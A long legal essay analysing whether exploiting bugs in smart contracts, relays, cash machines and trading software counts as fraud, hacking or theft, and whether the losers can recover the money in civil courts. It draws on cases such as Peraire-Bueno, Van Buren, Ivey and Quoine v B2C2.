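Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering. Lee (2025), a court reporter, quotes the prosecutors' description of a "novel scheme" to "exploit the very integrity of the Ethereum blockchain". In a joint motion to dismiss, which the law firm Steptoe has posted, the brothers argued that the indictment's novel theories violated due process because nobody had fair notice that such conduct was criminal. They also argued that the indictment left out essential elements of wire fraud, and pointed out that the alleged victims had programmed their bots to make sandwich trades.

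Clarke refused to dismiss the case in July 2025. That ruling is consistent with the later acquittal, because a judge deciding such a motion assumes the prosecution can prove everything in the indictment. The indictment alleged that the brothers had deceived the relay with a false signature. Whether anything they sent could have influenced the relay depended on how its code worked, which was a question for the trial.

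Blockworks' *Reasoning by analogy* reports that in closing arguments, at the end of a three-week trial, prosecutors accused the brothers of using "tricks and deception" to carry out a "bait and switch". The defence answered, "This is like stealing a base in baseball." The comparison assumes that the rules allowed what the brothers did, which the defence had to show. Baseball's rulebook lets a runner steal a base, and both teams know this before they start, but no document gave validators permission to look inside a block and then replace it. The defence's better point was that no document with legal force forbade it either.

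The jurors deliberated for three days and wrote in a note to the judge, "Some cried. Many have not slept", according to Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*. Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025, and one juror said afterwards that the case "was just too complicated". Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) called the result a setback for prosecutors. Within a week, the prosecutors wanted a new trial in 2026, according to Law360's *USA v. Peraire-Bueno*.

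The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) lists the prosecution as the "Sandwich Attacks" case, although the victims ran the sandwich bots. Their business can't have won them much sympathy, but it gave the brothers no legal defence. Many confidence tricks work because the victim hopes to take advantage of someone else, and the trickster is still guilty of fraud. The bots' trades are still relevant as evidence of what traders in this market could reasonably expect from one another.

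### What "honest" means for a validator

Prosecutors argued that the brothers had posed as an "honest validator", the term Ethereum's technical specifications use for a validator that follows the protocol. If running a validator amounts to telling others that you will follow the protocol, the brothers made a false statement before they sent any zeros.

Coin Center (2025), a cryptocurrency policy group, submitted a brief against this theory. It argued that "honest" validation means obeying the protocol's consensus rules, by which the network's computers agree on each block, and that aggressive competition within those rules is normal and even encouraged. The group also relied on an old legal principle, *damnum absque injuria*, or harm without legal injury. For example, a baker can't sue a rival for opening next door, even if the rival ruins the baker's business. In Coin Center's view, prosecutors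 were trying to turn this kind of loss into a crime.

Coin Center is right that "honest" has a technical meaning. Engineers design networks like Ethereum to keep working when some participants are dishonest, so it would be strange to treat joining one as a personal promise of good character. But the brothers' validator was dishonest in one slot even by Coin Center's definition, which is obedience to the consensus rules. It signed two conflicting blocks for that slot, and the brief itself gives producing conflicting blocks as an example of a protocol violation.

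A hearing in 2026 addressed whether a penalty in the software works like a rule. A charge for breaking a rule can be hard to tell apart from a price. A library that charges 20 cents a day for late books may not mind if readers pay to keep them another week, but a city that fines drivers for running red lights doesn't mean to sell them permission to do so.

The penalty for signing two blocks looks more like the traffic fine. The validator loses part of its deposit and must leave the network, and sellers don't usually expel customers for buying their service. The amount of the penalty is weak evidence of whether the designers meant to forbid the act. Losing $1,800 would hardly deter anyone who stood to make $25 million, but the designers set one penalty for every validator, and most could never gain anything like that much.

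If the penalty does express a rule, the brothers broke it, but that would help prosecutors only if breaking it also made something the brothers had conveyed false. In *Chanu*, the exchange's rules required good faith, so each order the spoofers placed implied a promise to honour it. To reach the same result here, a court would have to find that a validator's signature implies a promise to stand by the block, even though the only source for that promise is a program that deducts ether from validators who don't.

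### Clarke's reasons for the acquittal

After the mistrial, the brothers asked Clarke to acquit them or, failing that, to dismiss the indictment. The DeFi Education Fund filed a brief supporting their request that December. A judge can acquit after a hung jury under the same test that Subramanian applied after a guilty verdict.

Clarke's main finding, quoted by Chowdhary, was that the zeroed fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The relay would have handed over the same contents if both fields had been correct. On this evidence, the false fields could not have influenced the relay, so they were not material.

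Clarke also found nothing false in the trades themselves, which "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct", according to The Jerusalem Post. This reasoning covers the bait trades, which resembled the spoofers' orders in *Chanu* because the brothers wanted other traders to react to orders they planned to withdraw. But Ethereum had no counterpart to the exchange's good-faith rule. Clarke described it as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The charge of conspiracy to launder money also failed because it depended on the proceeds of the alleged fraud.

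Clarke accepted that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost, but ruled that this was not enough for fraud. The software hides a block until the validator has committed to it, and the brothers found a way to see the block and then break the commitment. The gap between what the code allowed and what it was meant to do was as clear as in The DAO's split function, but Clarke's ruling did not depend on finding that the brothers had complied with the software's intent.

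The ruling concerns only the evidence for the charges prosecutors had brought, so it does not make exploits of this kind legal. The judge did not approve of the brothers' conduct either. She wrote that the question was not whether it was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes".

Clarke's decision goes further than Subramanian's in one respect. A validator had deliberately put a false statement in a header, and Clarke still found that it could not support a conviction.

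### Can anyone deceive a check that never runs?

Under US criminal law, a lie can be material to wire fraud if it could have influenced the victim's decision, even if the victim did not rely on it. For example, a false salary on a loan application is material even if the loan officer approves the application without reading the salary, because loan officers care about salaries and this one might have read it. Chowdhary's summary of the reasoning, that a lie nobody relies on cannot be material, is therefore slightly too broad.

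With a person, then, there is a difference between a lie that had no influence and one that could have had none. For a program like the relay, the difference largely disappears. Write R for the relay's decision, s for the signature and f for the two fields. For any valid signature,

R(s, true f) = R(s, false f)

The relay's code did not use f at this step, so no value of f could have changed what it did. This version of the software would have done the same thing every time, unlike a careless loan officer, who might have looked more closely on another day.

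The prosecution's best reply is that courts could judge materiality by what the software was meant to check, just as they often judge it by what a reasonable person in the recipient's position would consider important. Ethereum's published specifications defined what belonged in the two fields. The relay's developers issued a patch within a day of the exploit, which suggests that they never intended the relay to release a block in return for an invalid header. And the bots' owners would not have made their trades if they had known that a validator could read and rearrange them. On this view, the missing check was an oversight by the relay's developers, and the brothers should not benefit from it.

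The specifications and the patch are good evidence of what the developers wanted the relay to do, and the brothers evidently understood it. But materiality requires a link between a falsehood and a decision, and here there was none. Suppose a theatre tells its ushers to inspect every ticket, and one usher waves through anyone holding a piece of paper. A man who walks in with a blank sheet knows that he should have paid, but it is hard to say that the sheet deceived the usher.

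The evidence about the bots' owners has a different weakness. Traders would often refuse a deal if they knew the other side's plans, but in most markets the other side has no duty to disclose them. The owners' ignorance helps prove fraud if the brothers told them something false or had a duty to speak. Clarke found no misrepresentation in the trades, and because the market had no terms of use, there was no obvious source for a duty to speak.

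A stronger argument concerns the signature, which the relay did check. The relay released the block because a validator had signed for it, but the brothers never meant to use that block. If a signature conveys an intention to propose the block, theirs was misleading about the one thing the relay's decision depended on. The zeros would then be irrelevant, much as the word "borrow" may be in Eisenberg's case, where the inflated price of the collateral mattered instead.

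Only Clarke's point about the missing terms of use can answer this argument, because her finding about the two fields doesn't address it. The signature was genuine in the sense that the code tested, since it came from the right validator and matched the header. To treat it as a promise as well, a jury would need some basis for saying that people who sign headers undertake to honour them, and the available basis was the specifications and the penalty. Reasonable people could differ about whether that is enough. The test for acquittal gives prosecutors the benefit of such doubts, so another judge could most easily have reached a different result on this part of the case.

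The ruling also has the awkward consequence that wire fraud law would protect users of software that checks its inputs badly, but not users of software that doesn't check them at all. If the relay had compared the fields with some record, and the brothers had got past it with a plausible forgery, prosecutors would have had a false statement that changed the program's behaviour. Yet the brothers would have done the same thing to the same traders for the same money. This is a strange way to distribute protection, particularly since users rarely know which kind of software they have, but it makes more sense given that fraud requires deceiving someone, not simply taking what they would have refused to give.

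### Why the government cannot appeal

Prosecutors could appeal Eisenberg's acquittal but generally cannot appeal this one, although both judges applied the same test. Eisenberg's jury had reached a guilty verdict that a successful appeal could restore, while the brothers' jury had reached no verdict. In *United States v. Wilson* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed appeals that would restore a jury's verdict because they don't require a second trial for the same offence, which the US Constitution forbids.

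The jury deadlocked, so an appeals court that disagreed with Clarke would have no guilty verdict to reinstate. The brothers would instead have to face a new jury, after a judge had already found the evidence against them insufficient. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977) that the government could not appeal in this situation. The judge in that case had discharged a deadlocked jury and acquitted the defendants a few days later. An acquittal of this kind stands even if the judge misunderstood the law.

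Prosecutors may normally retry a case after a hung jury, because the Supreme Court treats a deadlock as an unfinished trial, and they planned to retry the brothers. The acquittal ended the case, and Clarke directed the clerk to close it.

Clarke's choice of remedy affected whether the government could appeal. The brothers had asked for dismissal as an alternative to acquittal, and a dismissal for lack of fair notice would not have decided whether the evidence proved the crime. The government can usually appeal such a dismissal when the defendants asked for it. Clarke instead acquitted them on the evidence, a ruling the government cannot appeal.

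The brothers' acquittal is secure, but it is a weak precedent because it reflects one trial judge's view and no higher court will review it in this case. The Second Circuit may still address representations to software when it decides Eisenberg's appeal. If it took a broader view of fraud than Clarke did, that view would apply to other defendants, but the brothers would remain acquitted.

Double jeopardy protection covers only the same offence. Prosecutors could in principle charge the brothers under a law with different elements until the usual five-year limit runs out in April 2028, but they could not retry any issue that the acquittal necessarily decided. Any new charge could not rely on the claim that the two zeros deceived the relay.

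## Do other criminal laws and other countries give a different answer?

Judge Clarke did not decide whether the Peraire-Bueno brothers had committed a crime that prosecutors had not charged. Wire fraud requires a misrepresentation, but many other offences do not. Prosecutors can also charge an exploiter with hacking, damaging a computer or theft, and the same act may be a crime under only some of these laws.

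The lawyer Ostroff said in Troutman Pepper Locke's *No Rules* that one could read the Eisenberg ruling as a sign that federal prosecutors' current tools don't suit decentralised finance. Prosecutors have since used at least one of those tools successfully. In October 2026, a month before Clarke acquitted the brothers, another Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a man of computer fraud for exploiting a smart contract.

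### Open and closed gates

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered the case of a Georgia police sergeant who had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His login was valid, but his department allowed such searches only for police work. The court ruled six to three that he had not broken this law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a person who may obtain information for some purposes does not violate the act by obtaining it for others. To violate it, they have to enter a part of the computer that is off limits to them.

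The court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", a phrase Mann highlights in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*. Suppose an office worker's password opens the sales folder but not the payroll folder. It is hacking if the worker guesses a colleague's password to get into the payroll folder, but not if they sell the sales figures to a competitor, although that may break other laws.

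Anyone can call the Fern lender's borrowing function, so its gate is open. On this reading, an exploiter who uses only public functions has not exceeded authorised access, whatever they intended. This is close to "code is law", but it applies only to who may access the system.

Written rules could still count as a closed gate. In a footnote that Lawfare quotes, the court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count or also "limits contained in contracts or policies". The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* says that terms of service therefore remain a source of uncertainty, but predicts that courts will read the gate metaphor narrowly. Courts have good reason to do so, because otherwise a company could make conduct a federal crime by banning it in its terms of service.

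### Pressing the permitted buttons

Two gamblers had tested the same law a decade earlier. John Kane found a bug in Game King, a video poker machine, and he and his friend Andre Nestor used it in casinos in Nevada and Pennsylvania. The Laboratorium's *Computer Crime Law Goes to the Casino* (2013) describes the method, drawing on reporting by Kevin Poulsen. In outline, a player won a hand at a low stake, switched to another game, raised the stake and went back to the first game. The old win was still on the screen, and the machine would pay it again at the higher stake, so a $500 win could bring in another $5,000.

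Kane's run of jackpots at one Las Vegas casino made its managers suspicious, and state engineers found the bug. Prosecutors charged both men with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and with exceeding authorised access to a computer in order to defraud, according to Proskauer's *No Expansion of CFAA Liability for Monetary Exploit of Software Bug* (2013).

In October 2012 a magistrate judge recommended dismissing the hacking counts. He doubted that a video poker machine was the kind of computer the law protects, and he did not think the players had exceeded their access. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Magistrate Judge Concludes That Fraud Scheme Using Video Poker Machine Falls Outside* (2012) criticises the government's apparent view that exploiting a programming error is implicitly unauthorised. On that view, the words about authorisation would add nothing, and the law would cover any fraud that involved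 a computer.

Prosecutors dropped the hacking counts the next year, according to Card Player's *Hacking Charges Dropped Against Two Men Who Allegedly Exploited Bug*. A federal judge dismissed the remaining fraud charge shortly before Thanksgiving, according to Reason's *Video Poker 'Hackers' Cleared of Federal Charges*. No jury heard the case, so it shows only that the charges were hard to sustain.

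The Laboratorium calls Kane's case a hard one, and the difficulty is how to describe what the casino had authorised. The casino had invited customers to press any button in any order, and on that description, Kane did only what he was permitted to do. But it had not agreed to pay him twice for one win, let alone at ten times the stake. Both descriptions are true, but the first fits *Van Buren* better, because the casino had not closed any part of the machine to Kane.

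### False data and damaged computers

Shakeeb Ahmed, a security engineer formerly at Amazon, went to prison for two exploits on the Solana network in 2022. His targets were Nirvana Finance and an exchange, apparently Crema Finance. The exchange shared its trading fees among people who supplied it with tokens. Security Boulevard's *Ex-Security Engineer Gets Three Years in Prison for $12 Million Crypto Hacks* (2024) reports that Ahmed exploited a vulnerability in the exchange and inserted fake price data. The contract used this data to calculate his share of the fees, and he took about $9 million he had not earned.

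Ahmed's fake prices changed what the program did, since the exchange would have paid him far less if his data had been true. A wire fraud charge against him would therefore have had the link between falsehood and payment that was missing in the Peraire-Bueno case, where the brothers' zeros had no such effect.

Prosecutors first charged Ahmed with wire fraud and money laundering, but he pleaded guilty to a single count of computer fraud in December 2023, according to CoinDesk's *Hacker Sentenced to 3 Years in Prison for Stealing Over $12M* (2024). Judge Victor Marrero sentenced him to three years in prison in April 2024, and he had to forfeit $12.3 million and pay $5 million in restitution. The US Attorney in Manhattan called this the first conviction for hacking a smart contract, according to the IRS's *Former security engineer sentenced to three years in prison* (2024).

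A guilty plea is weak evidence of what the law forbids, because the defendant has agreed not to contest the charge. Ahmed never asked a judge to decide whether calling a public function with false data exceeds authorised access, and he pleaded guilty before the Eisenberg and Peraire-Bueno rulings gave defendants in his position more arguments.

Jonathan Spalletta did go to trial. Prosecutors accused him of stealing about $53 million from Uranium Finance, an exchange that closed soon afterwards. Law360's *Feds Wrap Up Case In $53M Uranium Finance Theft Trial* describes two thefts that relied on bugs in Uranium's contracts. Uranium's pools used the same formula as the Fern pool. Its developers had changed a constant in one part of the formula but not the matching constant, so the program accepted trades that cut the product of a pool's two holdings to about a hundredth of its previous value.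 With that mistake in the Fern pool, a trader could have put in $1 and taken about 99,000 of the 100,000 Fern.

Spalletta's case depended on a separate offence in the hacking act, which covers intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation by sending it commands. "Damage" includes impairing the integrity or availability of data or a program. The prosecution doesn't have to show that the defendant accessed a part of the computer that was off limits to them, so *Van Buren* is much less of an obstacle.

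In July, Spalletta told the judge that he did nothing malicious with the exchange's code, according to Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*. His lawyer later argued in closing that the exchange had lost its money but had not suffered damage. Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears* calls this an attack on the "linchpin charge".

The argument has some merit. The contracts ran the same code after the thefts as before, and the ledger accurately recorded who held what. A burglar who empties a safe without scratching it has not damaged the safe. But an exchange with empty pools can't serve its purpose, and a jury could fairly call that an impairment. *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* (Law360) reports that the verdict came quickly, and *Maryland Man Convicted of $50M Crypto Heist* (McClallen, 2026) lists the counts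 as computer fraud and money laundering.

Jurors don't explain their verdicts, so nobody can tell what they thought "damage" meant. A judge can also overturn such a verdict, as Subramanian did. But Spalletta's conviction shows that a jury will convict someone for using code as it ran, on a charge that doesn't require proof of a lie.

### Medjedovic in Ontario and Brooklyn

Prosecutors in Brooklyn have charged a Canadian, Andean Medjedovic, with the same damage offence. They accuse him of taking about $16.5 million from Indexed Finance in 2021 and $48.8 million from KyberSwap in 2023 (The Block, *Canadian charged with theft of $65 million worth of crypto*).

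Courts in Ontario dealt with him first. A company called Cicada 137 sued him there over some of the tokens from the Indexed Finance exploit. In December 2021 the Ontario Superior Court ordered him to hand them to a custodian until a trial, to keep them from disappearing. He did not comply or appear, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Cicada had to show a strong case to get the order, but the court did not finally decide whether the exploit was lawful.

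The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America against Andean Medjedovic* (2024), alleges that Medjedovic borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars in tokens for "deceptive trading". It alleges that he knew his trades would make the contracts "falsely calculate key variables", and that he then withdrew investors' money at artificial prices. The charges are wire fraud, unauthorised damage to a protected computer, attempted extortion and money laundering, according to Faegre Drinker's *Oh No, Canada!* (2025). The extortion charge concerns his alleged demand, after the KyberSwap exploit, for control of the service in return for half of the money.

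Some of these charges fit Medjedovic's conduct better than others. Under Subramanian's reasoning, which came three months after prosecutors unsealed the indictment, a trade that causes a program to compute a wrong answer is not necessarily a false statement to that program. The damage charge does not depend on a false statement, and neither does attempted extortion, which depends on the demand he made afterwards. He could therefore be guilty of attempted extortion even if a court accepted that everything he did on KyberSwap was within its code.

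Bathgate and Stansfield (2025) subtitle their article *Canadian Medjedovic Indicted for DeFi Fraud* "Rule of Law '2', Code is Law '0'?" The question mark is justified, because the first point was a set of temporary orders and the second is an indictment, which is only an accusation. Medjedovic was still at large when prosecutors announced the charges on 3 February 2025, according to the IRS's *Canadian national charged with stealing approximately $65 million in cryptocurrency* (2025).

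### When a cash machine pays too much

Theft usually depends on whether the owner consented to the taking. Courts had to apply this test to machines long before smart contracts existed, because cash machines also dispense money without a person approving each withdrawal.

In *Kennison v Daire* (1986), the High Court of Australia considered the case of a man who had closed his bank account but kept the card. He used it to withdraw $200 from a cash machine that had lost its connection to the bank's computer. The machine could check a customer's account before paying only when it was connected, and the bank had programmed it to pay up to $200 while offline to anyone with a card and the matching code.

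His lawyers argued that the bank had consented by programming the machine that way. The court disagreed and upheld his conviction for larceny, the older name for theft. The judges reasoned that a machine cannot consent on a bank's behalf, and that it was unrealistic to suppose the bank wanted to give money to people with no account. The card's conditions of use supported this conclusion.

Like the relay in the Peraire-Bueno case, the offline machine lacked a check. That helped the brothers against a fraud charge, but it didn't help Kennison against a theft charge, because a bank doesn't agree to a withdrawal by failing to stop it.

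The comparison with smart contracts is imperfect, however, because the cash machine belonged to a bank that had written conditions and obviously did not want former customers withdrawing money. A smart contract may have no owner, and its depositors have deliberately handed their money to a program that lends to strangers. Prosecutors would have to argue that the depositors agreed only to loans backed by real collateral. That argument is plausible for the Fern lender, because depositors would not knowingly lend $1.6 million against $80,000 of Fern. It would be harder to make where the code was the only description of the deal anyone had seen, or where the terms said the code prevailed, as The DAO's did.

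An Australian court reached the opposite result in *Moore v R* (2016). Moore's bank had kept honouring his withdrawals until he had taken about $2 million he didn't have. A trial court convicted him of obtaining money by deception and sentenced him to four and a half years, but the appeal judges acquitted him. Stacks Law Firm's *Was the man who made a bank withdrawal of $2 million* explains that he had not deceived the bank, so the prosecution relied on a law that extends "deception" to causing a machine to respond in a way the person is not authorised to cause, which was not enough to uphold the conviction. Like Kennison, Moore took money that his bank would not knowingly have given him, but he was charged with deception rather than theft, and his account was still open.

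China's best-known case of this kind began in April 2006, when a security guard named Xu Ting used a faulty cash machine in Guangzhou. The machine deducted only one yuan from his account for every 1,000 yuan he withdrew. Xu withdrew 175,000 yuan in 171 transactions, and a friend, Guo Anshan, took another 18,000, according to China Daily (2010). Guo turned himself in and got one year in prison. Xu hid from the police for more than a year, and in November 2007 a court sentenced him to life in prison for theft.

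Chinese law at the time prescribed at least a life sentence for stealing so much from a financial institution. After a public outcry and a successful appeal, the same court retried Xu in March 2008. It convicted him again but reduced his sentence to five years. It also fined him 20,000 yuan and ordered him to return the money. According to the South China Morning Post's *Life sentence for ATM withdrawal cut to five years*, the presiding judge said that Xu had done less social damage than the first sentence implied, that the offence had begun by accident, and that the court had considered media and public opinion. The Supreme People's Court approved the five-year sentence that summer, according to ATM Marketplace's *China upholds five-year jail sentence for ATM fraudster* (2008).

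The bank's error affected how severely the court punished Xu, but not whether he was guilty. A sentencing judge can divide responsibility between the programmer and the exploiter, whereas debates about "code is law" tend to assign all of it to one or the other. Xu's first overpayment could have happened to anybody, but by the last of his 171 withdrawals he could hardly have thought that the bank meant to pay him.

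### Cheating in good faith

Many exploiters say they believed their conduct was legitimate. English law gives little weight to that belief, largely because of a court ruling in a gambler's lawsuit against a casino.

Phil Ivey, a professional gambler, won £7.7 million at Punto Banco, a form of baccarat, over two days in August 2012 at Crockfords, a London club. He used a technique called edge-sorting. On some playing cards, the pattern on the back differs slightly between the two long edges. If a dealer turns the most valuable cards round and leaves the rest alone, a player who can see the edge of the next card knows whether it is likely to be good. According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Ivey v Genting Casinos (UK) Ltd*, Ivey never touched the cards himself. He persuaded the croupier, who thought he was superstitious, to turn them.

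Crockfords refused to pay, and Ivey brought a civil contract claim for his winnings. The casino argued that he had broken an implied term not to cheat. The trial judge accepted that Ivey sincerely believed edge-sorting was a fair way to beat the casino, but Ivey still lost at trial, in the Court of Appeal (*Ivey v Genting Casinos UK Limited*, 2016) and in the Supreme Court in 2017.

The Supreme Court held that Ivey had cheated whether or not he was dishonest. Punto Banco depends on nobody knowing which card comes next, and he had arranged the deck so that he did know. A card counter, who only watches and remembers, would not have interfered with the game. Most price manipulators would be more like Ivey than the card counter, since they create the false price they benefit from.

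The court also used the case to change the test for dishonesty. Under *R v Ghosh* (1982), English criminal juries had to find both that the conduct was dishonest by ordinary standards and that the defendant realised ordinary people would think so. The Law Gazette reports that the judges said the second part was wrong. They said a court should first establish what the defendant actually knew or believed about the facts, then ask whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest. Their comments on criminal law were not strictly binding because the case was civil, but the Court of Appeal adopted them for criminal trials in 2020.

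If a borrower receives far too much from a lending contract but genuinely believes the price feed is right, that mistake about the facts may well mean the borrower acted honestly. Under *Ivey*, someone who knows the price is false is not excused by believing that "code is law" makes the money theirs, because that is only a mistake about standards of honesty.

This is harsh on people whose peers all think exploiting loopholes is acceptable, and jurors may know little about decentralised finance. But under the old test, defendants with the lowest standards had the best defence. Dishonesty is also only one element of crimes such as theft and fraud, so English prosecutors would still have to prove the others.

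### The Platypus acquittal in France

In February 2023 someone took about $8.5 million from Platypus, a lending and exchange service on the Avalanche network. The attacker deposited collateral using a flash loan, borrowed Platypus' dollar-pegged coin, USP, and then got the collateral back through an emergency withdrawal function. That function never required the borrower to repay the USP, and it checked that the USP loan was within its limit before removing the collateral rather than after.

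Investigators traced the exploit within days, and French police arrested two brothers. Nobody at the trial disputed who had done it. According to ForkLog, the main defendant, Mohammed M., admitted the facts but called himself an "ethical hacker" and said he had meant to return the money and expected a 10% reward. The Block's *Platypus Finance hackers cleared of criminal charges* reports that he had accidentally locked most of the money where he couldn't reach it and recovered only about $270,000. Prosecutors asked for five years in prison.

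The Paris court acquitted both men on 1 December 2023. It rejected the charge of unauthorised access because anyone could use the contract, and the fraud charge because the prosecution had not shown any deception. The charges of money laundering and receiving stolen goods then failed. The judges reached much the same conclusions about access and deception as the American courts, though under quite different statutes.

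French law punishes anyone who fraudulently accesses a data system or remains in it. Université Paris-Saclay's *Intrusions frauduleuses dans un système de traitement automatisé de données*, a set of teaching slides, explains that "fraudulently" means knowing that one has no authorisation. It cites a 2002 case in which reading unprotected data with an ordinary web browser was not an offence. A public smart contract is even more clearly open, since its developers want strangers to use it. Remaining might be a better basis for a charge than entering, because someone who is allowed to enter a system can still know that parts of it are off limits.

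In *Relaxation of the Platypus hackers*, the lawyer Charpiat (2026) quotes the judge telling the defendant that he still had "a debt linked to the loan" and that Platypus would probably sue him. Charpiat objects that the court confused a smart contract, which is only a program, with a legal contract. He adds that even if there was a loan agreement, the court should have asked whether fraud made it invalid.

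The first objection is partly right, but a program can carry out a real loan, as Charpiat accepts. The second is stronger, because someone who borrows with a plan to remove the collateral a moment later has not taken out an ordinary loan that went wrong. But that argument again depends on deception, which the prosecution had failed to prove.

The Paris judge and Subramanian disagreed about whether someone who borrows from a program has to repay, but each view helped the defendant. Subramanian saw no obligation to repay, and so no false promise. In the Paris judge's view, the borrower did owe a debt, but failing to pay a debt isn't normally a crime.

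Charpiat urged prosecutors to appeal, but no appeal had been reported by early December 2026. The acquittal is a first-instance decision and does not bind other French courts.

### One trade under five laws

The table shows how these differences apply to the Fern trader. It leaves out the laws against market manipulation and assumes that the lender had no written terms.

| Offence | What prosecutors would need | The case against the Fern trader |
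|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A lie or other deception | Weak after Eisenberg's acquittal, unless creating the price counts as a representation |
| Unauthorised access | A closed gate | Very weak, because anyone could borrow |
| Computer damage | Intentional, unauthorised impairment of data or a program | Uncertain; Spalletta's jury convicted, but over a coding error |
| Theft | A dishonest taking without the owner's consent | Fairly strong under *Kennison*, if depositors' consent extended only to properly secured loans |
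| Cheating at gambling | Interference with the game | Strong on the conduct, but a loan isn't a bet |

The first two offences depend on how the trader interacted with the program, so the code as written matters most. For theft, a court must consider what the people behind the program would have agreed to, so their intent matters much more. The damage offence could depend on either the code or the intent, because judges have not settled whether a contract that runs exactly as coded can count as damaged.

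Prosecutors can't always charge theft. US federal law has no general theft offence, and courts in some countries have had to decide whether tokens count as property that can be stolen. Keeping the offences separate also lets people look up in advance what the law forbids. They couldn't do that if any conduct that ordinary people thought dishonest were a crime, though exploiters would then have no loopholes left.

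## Can the loser get the money back in a civil court?

A civil court can order people to hand over money even if they have done nothing that deserves punishment, because the judge is deciding who should bear the loss. The standard of proof is also lower than in a criminal trial, so the acquittals of Eisenberg and the Peraire-Bueno brothers don't settle who should get the money.

Judges have mostly relied on rules much older than computers. Under the law of unilateral mistake, a court can undo a bargain if one side was wrong about its terms and the other side knew. Under the law of restitution, people usually have to return money that somebody paid them by mistake. Both rules are harder to apply when two programs make the deal with no person watching.

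### Laser printers for S$66

On 8 January 2003 an employee working on a training template accidentally changed the price of a Hewlett Packard laser printer from S$3,854 to S$66. The new price appeared on websites run by Digilandmall, a Singapore retailer, and nobody there noticed for almost five days. By then 784 people had ordered more than 4,000 printers. The law journal note *Unilateral Mistake at Common Law and in Equity* reports that six of them had ordered 1,606. These six sued when Digilandmall refused to deliver.

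The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005) reproduces some of the buyers' messages. A friend told the first buyer that the price was probably an error. The buyer replied, "damn don't tell me they realised their error already", and ordered 100 printers. Others in the group, who included accountants and a lawyer, looked up the real price before ordering. One claimed he had thought only about his profit and never about a mistake. The trial judge called this argument inane, because the buyer could not have worked out his profit without learning what the printer was worth.

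People who make a mistake in a contract are normally still bound by the contract, since nobody could rely on a deal if the other side could cancel it by proving a private misunderstanding. But a buyer who knows that the seller doesn't mean the stated price can't hold the seller to it. In a 1939 English case, a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound instead of per piece. The trade normally priced skins by the piece, and the two sides had done the same in their earlier negotiations. The court decided that the buyer must have known about the mistake, so the contract was void.

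The Singapore Court of Appeal applied the same rule in the printer case. A court may find that a buyer knew of a mistake if he was "probably aware" of it, and a buyer who deliberately ignores an obvious mistake is treated as knowing about it. The court held on that basis that the six buyers had no contracts to enforce.

The judges were more lenient with a buyer who had only constructive knowledge of the mistake, meaning that he should have noticed it but didn't. The contract is then voidable at most, and only if the buyer also behaved improperly, for example by suspecting an error and keeping quiet about it. The difference matters to anyone who later buys the goods in good faith, because a void contract gives nobody any rights, but a court can protect innocent third parties when it decides whether to cancel a voidable one.

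Someone who finds a mispriced smart contract and exploits it by hand is in much the same position as the printer buyers, because their searches and messages show what they knew when they made the deal. A trader who leaves the decision to a program may be asleep when the program makes the deal.

### Ether at 250 times its price

The leading decision on such trades is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and its own program made about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades, which keep offers to buy and sell available to other users. The program based its prices on those on other exchanges.

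On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords for security reasons and forgot to update the program. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing orders for trades between ether and bitcoin. Somebody had switched off the alert for this failure. Over the next six days, other users' trades used up the remaining orders.

Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine to speculate in bitcoin. The exchange constantly calculated what it would cost them to buy the ether back, using the offers on its own order book. To use invented numbers, a customer who owed 100 ether at a price of 0.04 bitcoin each would normally need 4 bitcoin. If the only offers left were at 10 bitcoin each, the calculated cost would be 1,000 bitcoin. Late on 19 April the exchange calculated that both customers were short of collateral and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

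The best price available came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally based its offers on the 20 best orders on the book. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written in a fallback price because the program would otherwise fail if the book was empty. He first chose "a very high number", then cut it to 50 bitcoin per ether, and finally to 10.

B2C2 sold about 309 ether in 13 trades for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. One of the two customers buying the ether had only 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange had no check for that and spent roughly 3,000 on the customer's behalf. The next day, Quoine cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back.

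B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". A few weeks before the trades, Quoine had also warned in a risk statement on its website that it might cancel a transaction made at an "aberrant value". Quoine would probably have won if this statement had applied, but the judges held that it had never become part of the contract because Quoine had not given users enough notice of it. Quoine's main remaining defence was that its two customers had made a mistake and that B2C2 had no right to profit from it.

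### Whose mistake, and who knew?

Four of the five judges rejected the defence for two reasons. The first is that the mistake has to concern a term of the deal, not the circumstances around it. Under an English rule from 1871, a buyer who wrongly believes he is buying old oats has to take them even if the seller knows what he believes. The contract fails only if the seller knows that the buyer thinks the seller has promised old oats.

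The majority said that Quoine's customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would keep functioning, but had not misunderstood a term of the contract. One program had offered ether at 10 bitcoin each, another had accepted, and both had worked as their programmers intended.

The majority's second reason was that B2C2 did not know of any mistake. Both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, and a deterministic program has no knowledge of its own. The judges therefore asked whether the programmer, Boonen, when he wrote the fallback price, knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake.

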